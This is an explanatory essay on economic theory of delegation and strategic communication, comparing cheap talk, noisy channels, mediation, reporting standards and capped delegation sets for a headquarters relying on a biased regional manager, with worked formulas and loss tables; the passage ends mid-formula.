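# Rules versus discretion in delegated reporting: when a standardised reference point improves communication between a principal and an informed agent

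## What is the problem in relying on a better-informed agent?

Many decisions fall to someone who does not know enough to make them well. A treasury sets the budget of a programme that only the spending agency knows in detail, and an investor puts money into a company based on the company's own accounts. In economics, the *principal* is the party who bears the consequences of such a decision but lacks the information, and the *agent* is the party who has the information and reports it or acts on it. The principal could follow the agent's advice if both wanted the same thing, but when their interests differ, she has to decide how much freedom to give him and what rules should limit it.

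*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer whose headquarters must set the capacity of a new product line. A regional manager knows how ready the local suppliers are and whether the crews can do the work, which is hard to judge from a distance. Headquarters and the manager both want more capacity when conditions are good and less when they are bad. But the manager gains from running a larger division, so he always wants somewhat more capacity than headquarters does.

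Such a manager need not be dishonest. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, point to "empire building", the well-documented tendency of managers to invest more than the owners want. Pay linked to sales has the same effect, as Jain and Roy note, and so does a manager's sincere concern for activity in the region. Whatever the motive, headquarters has to rely on information from someone who would make a different choice.

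### The model, and the cost of ignoring the agent

Most of the theory uses one small model. The agent knows a fact that the principal does not, and the right action depends on it. This fact is called the *state*, written θ. In the example, θ is the quality of local conditions, scaled from 0 to 1 so that it also equals the capacity headquarters would choose if it knew those conditions, as a share of the largest plant under consideration. If that plant makes 100,000 units a year, θ = 0.6 means that headquarters should build for 60,000. The manager prefers a capacity of θ + b, where b is his *bias*, the distance between his ideal action and the principal's. With b = 0.1, he wants capacity for 70,000 units when 60,000 would be best for headquarters.

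The firm builds capacity a. The principal's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the agent's is −(a − θ − b)², so each is worse off when capacity is above or below their own ideal, and doubling the gap quadruples the harm. The principal's *loss* is the expected value of (a − θ)², the squared distance between the capacity built and her ideal, across all possible states. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, call this the uniform–quadratic–constant setting, meaning that every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, losses are quadratic, and the bias is the same in every state.

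Both parties are assumed to know b, although the manager's preferred capacity probably varies with the market. Jain and Roy allow for this variation in a version where the manager's preferred capacity responds more strongly to demand than headquarters' does, and neither side knows demand in advance. Once both have seen the same public forecast, however, the manager's incentives in communicating with headquarters depend only on the expected gap between their preferred capacities, which is again a single number known to both.

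Suppose first that headquarters ignores the manager and builds a fixed capacity a. The average of (a − θ)² over all θ from 0 to 1 is a² − a + 1/3, which equals (a − 1/2)² + 1/12. Headquarters can eliminate the first term by building for the average case, a = 1/2, but the second term does not depend on a. The principal's average loss from ignoring the agent is therefore at least 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root of 1/12 is about 0.29, so in the example even the best fixed capacity typically misses the right one by roughly 29,000 units.

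At the other extreme, headquarters lets the manager build what he likes. He picks θ + b, overshooting by b every time, so the loss is b². With b = 0.1 the loss is 0.01, roughly an eighth of the loss from ignoring him. With b = 0.3 it is 0.09, and headquarters would do better to ignore him. Delegating and ignoring him give equal losses at a bias of about 0.29.

Although headquarters knows the manager's bias, it cannot correct for it by deducting 0.1 from his figure, because he foresees the deduction. If θ = 0.6 and headquarters takes his word, he says 0.7. If it deducts 0.1 from whatever he says, he says 0.8 and still gets his 0.7. A larger deduction leads him to exaggerate more, until his reports reach the top of the scale and stop distinguishing good conditions from very good ones.

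The manager suffers from this too. When headquarters ignores him, his expected loss is 1/12 + b², about 0.093 in the example, because the plant is the wrong size for the conditions and, on average, smaller than he would like. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, headquarters would build exactly θ and his loss would fall to b², or 0.01. Vincent Crawford, one of the founders of the theory, makes the general point in an autobiographical essay, *Gray Eminence?* (2010), that before the agent learns the state, both parties would gain if he could commit to honesty. Once he knows the state, he would rather shade the report. The problem is therefore partly conflict and partly a lack of credibility, and a well-chosen arrangement may be able to repair the lack of credibility.

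The model makes several simplifying assumptions. The agent knows θ exactly, without effort or expense. In many organisations, as Ball and Gao stress, he has to spend effort or money to learn it, and may not bother if he has little say in the decision. The model also has only one division, so there are no decisions to coordinate. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) relax that assumption in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, where several managers each know their own local conditions and the firm also needs their decisions to match. Finally, the principal cannot induce the agent to tell the truth with payments that depend on the report or the outcome. Leaving out such payments looks odd in a subject so concerned with incentives, and the history of the theory helps to explain it.

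### Two origins

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström (2016) recalls encountering this problem in his first job, as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. His most urgent task was to collect data for a linear programming model, with thousands of variables, that was meant to help top management decide where to invest. The factory managers distrusted a 23-year-old mathematician from headquarters, and they wanted to know what numbers to give him so that their own plans would get the money. After some months he concluded that the project was misguided, partly because the data varied in quality and people disagreed about them, especially where factories depended on one another, and partly because he had grown worried that managers would game the numbers.

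He then tried to fix the incentives by charging factories for the funds they borrowed, at a rate set partly by something like a market inside the firm. Holmström considers this a failure, and he later came to believe that strong financial incentives within firms can do serious harm and that attempts to bring the market inside are generally misguided. One career doesn't prove this, but it makes it reasonable to ask what a principal can achieve without payments, by controlling who decides and within what limits.

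Holmström's theory of delegation addresses this problem. It goes back to his doctoral work at Stanford and a working paper, *On Decentralization, Incentives and Control*, both from 1977. A discussion paper, *On The Theory of Delegation*, followed in 1980 and was published in 1984. In the theory, the principal draws up a list of permitted actions, the *delegation set*, and the agent chooses the one he prefers. A longer list lets the agent use more of what he knows, but it also lets him act more on his bias.

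The theory depends on *commitment*, the principal's ability to bind herself in advance to a rule she may later wish to break. Suppose headquarters has promised to build whatever the manager asks for, and he asks for 70,000 units. Headquarters knows his bias, so it can work out that the right figure is 60,000, and it would now like to go back on the promise. Alonso and Matouschek describe this problem with a phrase from the economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, who say that decision rights delegated inside a firm are always "loaned, not owned".

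It matters little whether headquarters or the manager formally makes the decision. If the manager may choose from a list, he takes the item nearest to θ + b in each state. Headquarters could instead ask him for θ and promise to choose the item on that list nearest to his report plus b. He would have no reason to misreport, and the plant would have the same size in every state. Without the promise, headquarters would merely be consulting him. Holmström recognised the equivalence between delegation and a promised decision rule, and Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, build on it: without payments, designing a decision rule amounts to choosing the set of actions open to the agent.

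In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a principal who makes no promise about how she will use the agent's reports. She hears him out and then does whatever seems best to her. His reports are *cheap talk*, meaning that they cost nothing to send, cannot be verified and bind nobody. As Crawford recalls, most economists at the time assumed that such talk could carry no information, partly because Michael Spence's model of the job market had drawn attention to signals that are costly to send. The assumption is correct when two parties are in pure conflict, since a message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, who would stop sending it. But Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* had made it clear that talk works very well between people who only need to coordinate. Crawford wanted to know what happens when interests are only partly aligned, as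 they are between headquarters and its manager.

The two lines of work were connected from the start, since Crawford and Sobel cite Holmström's discussion paper. They were not the only starting points. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, credits Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey, whose paper circulated in 1981, alongside Crawford and Sobel. He also distinguishes cheap talk from an approach due to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which the agent can keep silent but cannot lie because others can verify what he discloses. Others could verify a signed supply contract, for example, but not the manager's judgement that his suppliers are nearly ready.

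### Two meanings of "rule", and four arrangements

Holmström's rules are about decisions, and firms have many such rules. Alonso and Matouschek describe some used in capital budgeting. In some firms, a division manager can approve projects up to a certain size, but larger ones go to his superiors. In others, he can make decisions that affect the daily running of the division, but not those that affect the future of the whole firm.

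An accounting standard prescribes how the agent arrives at the figure he reports, rather than limiting what anyone may build or buy. The reader of the figure is free to act on it as she pleases. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, groups accounting standards with audit checklists, bank stress tests and structured grading rubrics, and contrasts them with a channel of qualitative judgement that has no fixed reference.

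"Discretion" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the agent freely chooses the action or that he freely chooses his words. A manager can have either kind without the other. He may write whatever he likes in a proposal that headquarters then decides on, or he may control his budget but report every quarter on a fixed form. A proof that a spending cap is better than unrestricted spending is therefore not enough reason to prefer a checklist to a conversation. The cap limits how far the manager can act on his wishes, while the checklist changes how much he loses by misstating the facts.

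With both meanings in view, headquarters has four arrangements to compare.

Headquarters can delegate the decision to the manager. He then sets capacity as he sees fit, and the loss is b², provided that headquarters does not intervene.

Headquarters can listen to informal advice. The manager says what he likes, and headquarters draws its own conclusions and decides. This is convenient because no one has to commit to anything, but it exposes headquarters to the exaggeration described above. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the manager ends up conveying only a rough range in which conditions lie.

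Headquarters can restrict the manager's decision by announcing in advance a *delegation set*, the set of capacities the manager may choose from. The simplest is a *cap*, which sets only an upper limit, such as 90,000 units. This manager errs only by choosing too much capacity, so a cap is the natural restriction to try, though headquarters has to work out where to set it. Here too, headquarters must be able to keep its word.

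Alternatively, headquarters can standardise the report. It keeps the decision but ties what the manager says to a *reference point*, z, which is a standard, score or estimate that he is penalised for departing from. For example, he might have to fill in a site-readiness checklist whose items add up to a score. He can still report a higher number than the score supports, but he then faces a penalty, perhaps the work of justifying the figure or the risk of trouble with the auditors. Bertomeu also counts ethical discomfort. The strength of this penalty is the *reporting cost*, c. Somebody must maintain and enforce the standard, but headquarters doesn't have to commit in advance to how it will use the report.

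The principal's loss is the common measure for all four arrangements, and an arrangement is worth having only if it brings that loss below 1/12. The formula (a − θ)² leaves out the time the manager spends defending an inflated score, which is a burden on him and quite possibly on the firm. This omission makes no difference for the first three arrangements, because talking and choosing impose no burden in the model. But a reporting standard may keep the principal's loss low and still be a burdensome way to find out how large a plant to build.

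## How much can an informal report convey when interests differ?

When headquarters only listens to informal advice, the manager's incentive to exaggerate rules out an exact and honest figure, but his answer may still convey some information. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much by looking for an *equilibrium*, in which the manager cannot gain by reporting differently and headquarters cannot gain by responding differently to what he reports.

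### Why reports come in ranges

Different messages matter only if headquarters responds to them by building different capacities. The manager prefers whichever of two neighbouring capacities is nearer to his own ideal, θ + b, so he chooses the lower one only when θ + b is below their midpoint. Headquarters sets the lower capacity equal to the average of the states in which he chooses it. All those states are at least b below the midpoint, so the lower capacity is too, and the two capacities must be at least 2b apart.

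With b = 0.1, the plants that headquarters builds in response to different messages must therefore differ by at least 20,000 units. An honest report to the nearest thousand would need plant sizes only 1,000 units apart. This is why neither full honesty nor slightly less precise reporting can be sustained.

Since the manager always goes for the nearest capacity, the states that lead to any one capacity form an unbroken range. In effect he tells headquarters which of N ranges contains θ, and headquarters, knowing no more than that, builds for the middle of the range. Call the boundaries between ranges t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and t_N = 1. A manager whose conditions lie exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If he preferred the upper one, so would a manager in slightly worse conditions, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. Indifference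 means that his ideal capacity lies halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges:

t_i + b = ½ [ (t_{i−1} + t_i)/2 + (t_i + t_{i+1})/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) + 4b.

Each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If neighbouring ranges were equally long, the manager's bias would lead him to claim the upper one at the boundary. The upper range therefore has to be long enough that claiming it would bring a plant too large even for him.

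If the lowest range has length ℓ, the N ranges together have length Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this must equal 1. The lowest range therefore has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which is positive only if

b < 1/(2N(N − 1)).

A report can distinguish two ranges only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the manager's report conveys no information, an outcome economists call *babbling*. Reports become more precise only slowly as interests converge. Even with a bias of 0.01, the manager can distinguish just seven ranges, the lowest about 0.02 long and the highest about 0.26.

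The loss follows from the lengths. Within a range of length ℓ the average squared error is ℓ²/12, and θ falls in that range with probability ℓ, so the range contributes ℓ³/12. Adding up all N ranges gives

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss that N equal ranges would leave. The second is the extra loss because the ranges are unequal.

The constant step of 4b is specific to the simple model, but Crawford and Sobel derived reporting in ranges under much more general assumptions about payoffs and probabilities. Their theorem that such equilibria exist is correct, but their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired.

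### A manager with a bias of 0.1

A bias of 0.1 lies between 1/12 and 1/4, so the manager can convey at most two messages. The lower range has length 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the upper one 0.7. Headquarters builds for 15,000 units if he says "poor", which he does when θ is below 0.3, and for 65,000 if he says "good", which he does when θ is above 0.3. At the boundary he wants 40,000 units, halfway between the two.

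Headquarters cannot draw the line in the middle of the scale, though it might prefer to. If "good" meant θ above 0.5, headquarters would respond to the two words by building 25,000 and 75,000 units. The manager would then say "good" whenever he wanted more than 50,000, which happens when θ exceeds 0.4. Once headquarters noticed, it would build 20,000 and 70,000, and he would start saying "good" from 0.35 upwards. The boundary would next fall to 0.325 and eventually settle at 0.3.

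The loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 when headquarters ignores the manager. The typical error falls from about 29,000 units to about 17,600, so even this crude report helps considerably. Most of the remaining error comes from reports of "good", which cover everything from mediocre to perfect conditions. "Poor" is more precise because reporting it goes against the manager's interest.

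The two categories in this firm arise without anyone designing them, because finer ones would not be believable. Asking for percentages would not change that. *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein 1989) explains central bankers' vagueness in the same way. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, knows its own policy goals and would like to influence what the public expects. A precise statement of its goals would therefore not be credible, but the Fed can credibly give a range that contains them. A vague report may thus be as precise as its reader could believe, so vagueness is not good evidence that the writer is careless or has something particular to hide.

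### Which equilibrium will people settle on?

The loss of 0.031 is the lowest that informal talk can achieve at this bias, but the derivation does not guarantee that the parties will reach it. If headquarters ignores whatever the manager says, he has no reason to choose his words with care, and if his words are unrelated to conditions, headquarters is right to ignore them. This outcome, called babbling, is always an equilibrium. Whenever an equilibrium with N messages exists, so does one with any smaller number. At b = 0.05 the parties may end up with three ranges, two or one, with losses of about 0.016, 0.023 and 0.083 respectively.

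Crawford and Sobel showed that both parties prefer the finest equilibrium before the manager learns θ, which is the usual argument for selecting it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this argument compelling, because the manager may prefer a different equilibrium once he knows θ. When θ = 0.4 and b = 0.1, for example, he wants 50,000 units, which is what he gets under babbling. The two-message equilibrium gives him 65,000. With the same b, he prefers babbling for every θ between 0.225 and 0.475, a quarter of all cases.

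The standard refinements of game theory do not help to choose among the equilibria. They restrict what a listener may infer from a message that nobody was expected to send, but in cheap talk, where messages do not directly affect payoffs, every message may already be in use. Joseph Farrell proposed a criterion specifically for cheap talk, based on new messages with an agreed literal meaning. In the uniform–quadratic model, however, it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

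Chen and colleagues propose a condition called *no incentive to separate*, which applies only to the agent in the lowest state, θ = 0. He must like his equilibrium outcome at least as much as the one he would get if he could prove the state. With b = 0.1 he wants 10,000 units, and headquarters would build nothing if it knew the truth. Under babbling he gets 50,000 units, which is 40,000 too many. He would rather reveal the state and be 10,000 short, so babbling fails the condition. In the two-message equilibrium he gets 15,000 units, only 5,000 from his ideal, so he prefers not to reveal the state and the condition is met.

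Likewise, at every bias in this model, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes. The manager at θ = 0 is content if the lowest range is no longer than 4b, and if it is longer, there is room for another range below it.

One reason to expect behaviour to satisfy this condition is that the claim "conditions are as bad as they can be" is easy to believe, since a manager in better conditions would rather headquarters knew the truth. Chen and colleagues also examine slightly altered games, in which there is a small chance that the agent is honest and the principal trusting, or in which lying carries a small penalty. As the alteration shrinks to nothing, equilibria in which higher states never lead to lower reports approach ones that satisfy the condition. This is a good argument where a little honesty is plausible, but it does not rule out babbling. Jain and Roy, who assume the finest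 equilibrium, acknowledge that their results would not hold if the parties babbled.

Replacing "poor" and "good" with a scale from 1 to 10 does not help if the manager may tick any mark and headquarters may react as it likes. The derivation above applies to the marks just as it did to the words, so at b = 0.1 the ten marks can lead to at most two different plants. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, study a somewhat stricter scale, on which the manager never gives a lower mark to better conditions and headquarters never responds to a higher mark with a smaller plant. This restriction leaves the set of possible equilibrium outcomes unchanged.

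The order of the marks helps the parties find the finest equilibrium. Gordon and colleagues show that if each side keeps adjusting to the other, as in the example where the boundary moved from 0.5 to 0.3, they reach this equilibrium from any starting point, provided the scale has enough marks. Even babbling does not last, because headquarters would have to read an unused low mark as a sign of the worst conditions.

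The manager uses only the top of the scale. With b = 0.1 he ticks 9 when θ is below 0.3 and 10 when it is above, so a 9 is bad news. With b = 0.05 he uses 8, 9 and 10, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The form could convey more only if the manager were penalised for an unjustified mark. Bertomeu's model of reports tied to a reference point gives these same ranges when the reporting cost is exactly zero.

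### Adding noise on purpose

Making the channel between headquarters and the manager less reliable can also improve matters, while leaving headquarters free to decide and the manager free to choose his words. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace the idea to an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson. A sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and he releases it in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds, but otherwise he cannot tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent. In Myerson's game, this allows the two to communicate where reliable messages would convey nothing, and both are better off.

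Blume and colleagues apply the idea to Crawford and Sobel's model. Their errors replace the manager's message with a random one, but they point out that a channel that only loses messages works just as well. Suppose that b = 0.1 and that one message in 126 is lost. The manager stays silent when θ is below 0.04, writes "fair" when it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and writes "good" above that. Headquarters builds for 18,000 units after "fair" and 66,000 after "good", the midpoints of the two ranges. If headquarters receives no message, conditions are probably terrible, but about one silence in six is a lost message. The average state behind a silence is 0.10, so headquarters builds for 10,000.

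With a reliable channel, three messages are impossible at this bias. Headquarters would infer from silence that θ was below 0.04 and build for 2,000 units. A manager at θ = 0.04 wants 14,000, so he would rather write "fair" and get 18,000. The occasional lost message raises the response to silence from 2,000 to 10,000. Since 14,000 is halfway between 10,000 and 18,000, he no longer gains by writing "fair". Noise weakens the incentive to exaggerate because headquarters can no longer be sure that silence means bad news, so the manager loses less by staying silent.

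At the top of the scale, doubt would lower headquarters' response, moving it away from what the manager wants. The code avoids this because headquarters never receives "fair" or "good" by mistake.

Blume and colleagues calculate that headquarters' loss would fall from 0.0308 to 0.0280 if it could learn the three ranges without error. Missing messages raise this to 0.0285, and the inability to distinguish a lost message from a deliberate silence raises it to 0.0300. Overall, the noise reduces the loss by less than 3 per cent, which hardly justifies deliberately making internal communication less reliable.

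Noise matters more when the bias lies between 1/4 and 1/2, where a reliable channel conveys nothing. At b = 0.3, the best arrangement loses roughly one message in seven. The manager writes only when θ is above about 0.13, and headquarters builds 30,000 units if it receives no message and about 57,000 if it receives one. Headquarters' loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070.

### The best a mediator can do

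Losing messages at random is only one possible procedure. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, ask what the best procedure would achieve. In their model, a neutral mediator hears the manager in private and then recommends a capacity according to a fixed and known procedure. The procedure must make it best for the manager to tell the mediator the truth and, because headquarters may disregard the recommendation, best for headquarters to follow it.

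Headquarters follows the advice only if each recommended capacity equals the average state behind it. It follows that the variance of the recommendations and the principal's remaining loss add up to 1/12. The truth-telling requirement determines how the manager's payoff changes from one state to the next, given the average recommendation in each state. When Goltsman and colleagues combine the two requirements, nearly everything about the procedure cancels out. With the terms rearranged, their result is

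loss = ⅓ [ b(1 − b) + the manager's loss when θ = 0 ].

The formula also covers ordinary talk, which is mediation by someone who only passes messages on. With b = 0.1 and babbling, a manager at θ = 0 gets a plant 0.4 from his ideal, so his loss is 0.16 and the formula gives a loss of 0.083 for headquarters. With two messages, the plant is 0.05 from his ideal, so his loss is 0.0025 and headquarters' loss is 0.0308. Since his loss cannot fall below zero, no mediator can bring headquarters' loss below b(1 − b)/3. The noisy channel reaches this limit because a manager at θ = 0 stays silent and gets exactly the 10,000 units he wants. For any bias up to 1/2, a channel with the right amount of noise is as good for headquarters as any mediation procedure.

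| Bias b | Messages in ordinary talk | Loss with ordinary talk | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |

The gain from mediation is greatest at a bias of 1/4, where mediation removes a quarter of the loss. The gain is zero at certain smaller biases, including 1/8 and 1/18. Jain and Roy express it as (2N²b − 1)²/(12N²), which is zero when the bias b equals 1/(2N²).

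When mediation helps, the mediator has to randomise. A mediator who only relays or withholds information adds nothing, since the manager could have withheld it himself. In the example with b = 0.1, the mediator could recommend 10,000 units one time in 126 whatever the manager reports, and otherwise recommend 10,000, 18,000 or 66,000 depending on the range reported. The procedure works only if the mediator keeps to it and never discloses which recommendations were random. Headquarters can still build what it likes, but it has to accept a fixed rule for communication and refrain from asking the manager directly.

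For biases up to 1/8, the parties can do as well without a mediator by using a two-stage conversation that Goltsman and colleagues take from Krishna and Morgan. With b = 0.1, the manager first states whether θ is above 0.2. At the same moment, both sides announce random numbers that together determine whether the conversation can continue, so neither side controls the outcome. If θ is below 0.2, headquarters builds a plant of 10,000 units. If θ is above 0.2, the conversation stops with probability 4/9 and headquarters builds 60,000. Otherwise, the manager says whether θ is above 0.4, and headquarters builds 70,000 if it is and 30,000 if it is not. When θ is just below 0.2, the manager would like nearly 30,000 units, but the risk of getting 60,000 deters him from claiming that θ is higher. The loss is again 0.030. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation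 with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator.

When b is above 1/2, headquarters can do no better than build for the average case under any procedure, even one with a binding arbitrator. At b = 0.1, the lowest loss any procedure can achieve is 0.030, three times the loss from letting the manager decide.

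## Why can a fixed rule beat both free choice and free talk?

If a manager's bias is small, headquarters does better by letting him choose freely than by taking any form of advice from him, but at larger biases free choice is worse than ignoring him. Holmström's delegation sets, which limit the decisions the manager can choose from, improve on free choice in both cases, as long as headquarters keeps its promise to accept any decision within them.

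### A promised response is a menu

The standard example of the model in *On The Theory of Delegation* has the same manager, bias and squared losses as the cheap-talk model, and differs only in the order of moves. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe it as a cheap-talk game in which the principal moves first. She commits to an action for every message she might receive, and the agent then chooses his message knowing which action it will lead to.

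The equivalence between a promised response and a list of permitted actions also holds for reporting forms. Suppose headquarters asks the manager to score local conditions from 1 to 10 and gives him a table showing the plant capacity it will build for each score. Nobody checks the scores. The form may define each score, but the manager has no reason to read the definitions. He picks the capacity he likes best and enters the corresponding score, so headquarters could have given him the list of capacities without the form.

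The same reasoning applies to interviews, written proposals and any other kind of report, provided that the report affects the manager only through the plant. A bonus for low scores would break the equivalence, because he would then care which of two scores he entered even if both led to the same plant, and so would a penalty for an unjustified score. Without either, a standardised form with fixed consequences only restricts decisions, even though it looks like a rule about reporting.

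As Jain and Roy point out, headquarters can promise to act as it would in any equilibrium of ordinary talk, so the ability to commit cannot hurt it and usually helps. At b = 0.1, talk leads to plants of 15,000 or 65,000 units and a loss of 0.031. Headquarters could promise the manager a choice between those two plants, but a choice between 26,000 and 74,000 units is better. He then takes the larger plant when he wants more than 50,000 units, which happens when θ is above 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.026.

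Without the promise, headquarters would not keep to these two plant sizes. Once the manager had chosen the smaller plant, headquarters would know that θ was below 0.4 and would want to build 20,000 units instead of 26,000. The manager admits to poor conditions because he can count on the extra 6,000. A promise also removes the requirement that plant sizes be at least 2b apart, because headquarters no longer sets each size to the average of the states in which the manager chooses it. Headquarters can keep adding capacities to the list until every one is available, which is free choice and has a loss of 0.010.

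With two managers, the list offered to one can depend on what the other reports. Gan, Hu and Weng (2021), in *Optimal Contingent Delegation*, show that any committed rule can be written this way if each manager cares only about his own division and the rule must make honesty his best choice whatever his colleague does.

### Where to put the cap

Free choice still leaves an overshoot of b in every state, and a cap can remove some of it. Under a cap of κ, the manager builds θ + b when θ is at most κ − b, and κ when θ is higher.

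Moving the cap slightly changes the plant only in those high states. The best cap is therefore the plant that headquarters would choose if it knew only that θ lay between κ − b and 1, which is the midpoint of that range:

κ = ½ (κ − b + 1), so κ = 1 − b.

For b = 0.1 the cap is 90,000 units. When θ is below 0.8, the manager builds as much as he wants, which is 10,000 units too many. Above that he builds 90,000, and the excess when θ is between 0.8 and 0.9 balances the shortfall when θ is above 0.9.

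The loss has two parts. In the states below 1 − 2b, the squared error is b². In the remaining stretch, of length 2b, the error runs evenly from +b down to −b, so its average square is b²/3. Together,

loss = b²(1 − 2b) + ⅔b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

At b = 0.1 this comes to 0.0087. As the bias b grows, the cap, 1 − b, falls, and the smallest plant the manager would ever want, b, rises. The range of capacities he uses therefore narrows, until at b = 1/2 only one is left. When b is 1/2 or more, headquarters does best to build 50,000 units whatever he knows.

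Ball and Gao state the same condition for a wide class of payoffs and distributions: the cap should be the action the principal would choose knowing only that the agent has reached it. So when the manager asks for the maximum, headquarters has no wish to break its promise, because it would build the maximum on that evidence anyway. It is tempted to break its promise when he asks for less, because his request then reveals θ exactly.

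### Why a ceiling and nothing else

Headquarters might also consider a minimum size, a short list of standard sizes or a ban on some middle range. None of these helps in the simple model, and Jain and Roy's proof shows why. If the plant differs from the manager's ideal by e, it differs from headquarters' ideal by e + b, and the squared error is

b² + 2be + e².

Headquarters does better than under free choice only if e is negative, meaning the manager builds less than he would like. A minimum size makes e positive, so it leaves headquarters worse off.

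A ban on a middle range lowers some of the manager's choices and raises others. With b = 0.1 and a ban on capacities between 40,000 and 60,000, a manager who wants 45,000 units settles for 40,000, which suits headquarters, but one who wants 55,000 goes up to 60,000, which does not. Across the gap, e averages zero, so the middle term of the formula cancels and e² raises the average loss in those states from 0.010 to about 0.013. A ceiling works better because it leaves the manager no higher option.

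A ceiling improves on free choice only in states less than b away from it, where its error u is smaller than the manager's overshoot, b. In each of these states it reduces the squared error by b² − u², and adding up the reductions for u between −b and b gives (4/3)b³. No list of capacities can achieve a larger total reduction, and a ceiling at 1 − b achieves this maximum because the whole range of states within b of it fits on the scale.

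Lotteries do not help either. In what Goltsman and colleagues call *arbitration*, both parties bind themselves to a third party's recommendation. This has the same value as the best delegation set. They find that a mediator should add noise to what he passes on, because the noise keeps headquarters willing to follow his advice. An arbitrator should not, because headquarters is already bound to follow his recommendation.

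### The arrangements compared

The table gives the principal's loss under each arrangement, with the finest equilibrium for ordinary talk.

| Bias b | Ignoring the agent | Unrestricted choice | Cheap talk | Best mediator | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
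| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At b = 0.3, neither free choice nor free talk improves on ignoring the manager, but a cap of 70,000 units reduces the loss by about 35 per cent, to 0.054.

The cap works because it uses the manager's information only when θ is below 0.4. In those states he builds the plant he wants, between 30,000 and 70,000 units, and the loss is 0.09. Headquarters accepts this loss because it in effect learns how bad conditions are. When θ is above 0.4, he builds 70,000 units regardless. His knowledge would still be useful there, but using it would mean accepting an extra 30,000 units every time, a loss of 0.09, while a plant fixed at 70,000 gives an average loss of only 0.03. The average loss across all states is therefore 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.054.

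The manager also gains from the cap. His expected loss is 0.072, compared with 0.173 when headquarters ignores him, so both would agree to the cap before he learns θ. The two sides do not always agree in this way. Melumad and Shibano (1991) show in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* that when the parties disagree strongly enough, introducing communication can benefit the decision maker and harm the informed party. They suggest that this may help explain why the law limits the information decision makers can elicit and why people try to avoid talking before a decision.

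When the bias b is small, most of the benefit comes from letting the manager decide, with or without a cap. The cap removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss from free choice, which is 7 per cent at b = 0.05 and 13 per cent at b = 0.1, but 40 per cent at b = 0.3. Free choice does better than the best mediator for any bias below 1/4. A principal who can make a binding promise to a manager with a small bias therefore gains little from fine-tuning the cap, but would lose a lot by taking the decision back and asking for advice.

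The cap's advantage over ordinary talk is greatest at b = 1/4, where talk stops conveying any information. The loss under the cap is then 0.042, half of what headquarters would otherwise bear. For very small biases, the absolute difference is small but the ratio is large, because the loss under a cap grows with the square of the bias, whereas the loss under mediation is initially about a third of the bias. At b = 0.01, the loss from talk is more than thirty times the loss from the cap.

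In Jain and Roy's version of the problem, the manager's bias depends on expected demand, so a headquarters that relies on cheap talk may commission a blurred forecast to keep his advice informative. In their main example, where the expected bias is 0.08, being able to commit to a decision rule cuts headquarters' expected loss by about 72 per cent. Headquarters then commissions no forecast, because the cap already deals with the conflict that the blurring was meant to soften.

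When the possible biases are larger, a forecast can still be useful, and the rule becomes a separate cap for each forecast. Jain and Roy compare it to a fiscal rule that limits a spending agency's budget according to the official economic outlook. If the forecast raises the expected bias above 1/2, the agency has no discretion.

### When to forbid the middle

An *interval* is a set of permitted actions with no gaps, and a cap is the simplest case. According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved in 1977 that an interval is best in the uniform–quadratic–constant setting, and later authors relaxed its assumptions. Melumad and Shibano let the bias change linearly with the state. Martimort and Semenov (2006) kept the bias constant but allowed other probability distributions, and Amador and Bagwell (2013) went beyond quadratic losses. Alonso and Matouschek, in their paper on optimal delegation, kept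 quadratic losses but allowed any form of bias, and found a necessary and sufficient condition for an interval to be best.

Unequal probabilities matter because a gap pushes the manager down in some states and up in others. If the lower states are much more likely, the downward pushes may prevail. Let f be the probability density of the states at which the manager would choose from some narrow range of width g, and f′ its slope. Banning that range changes headquarters' loss by approximately

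(g³/12)(f + b f′).

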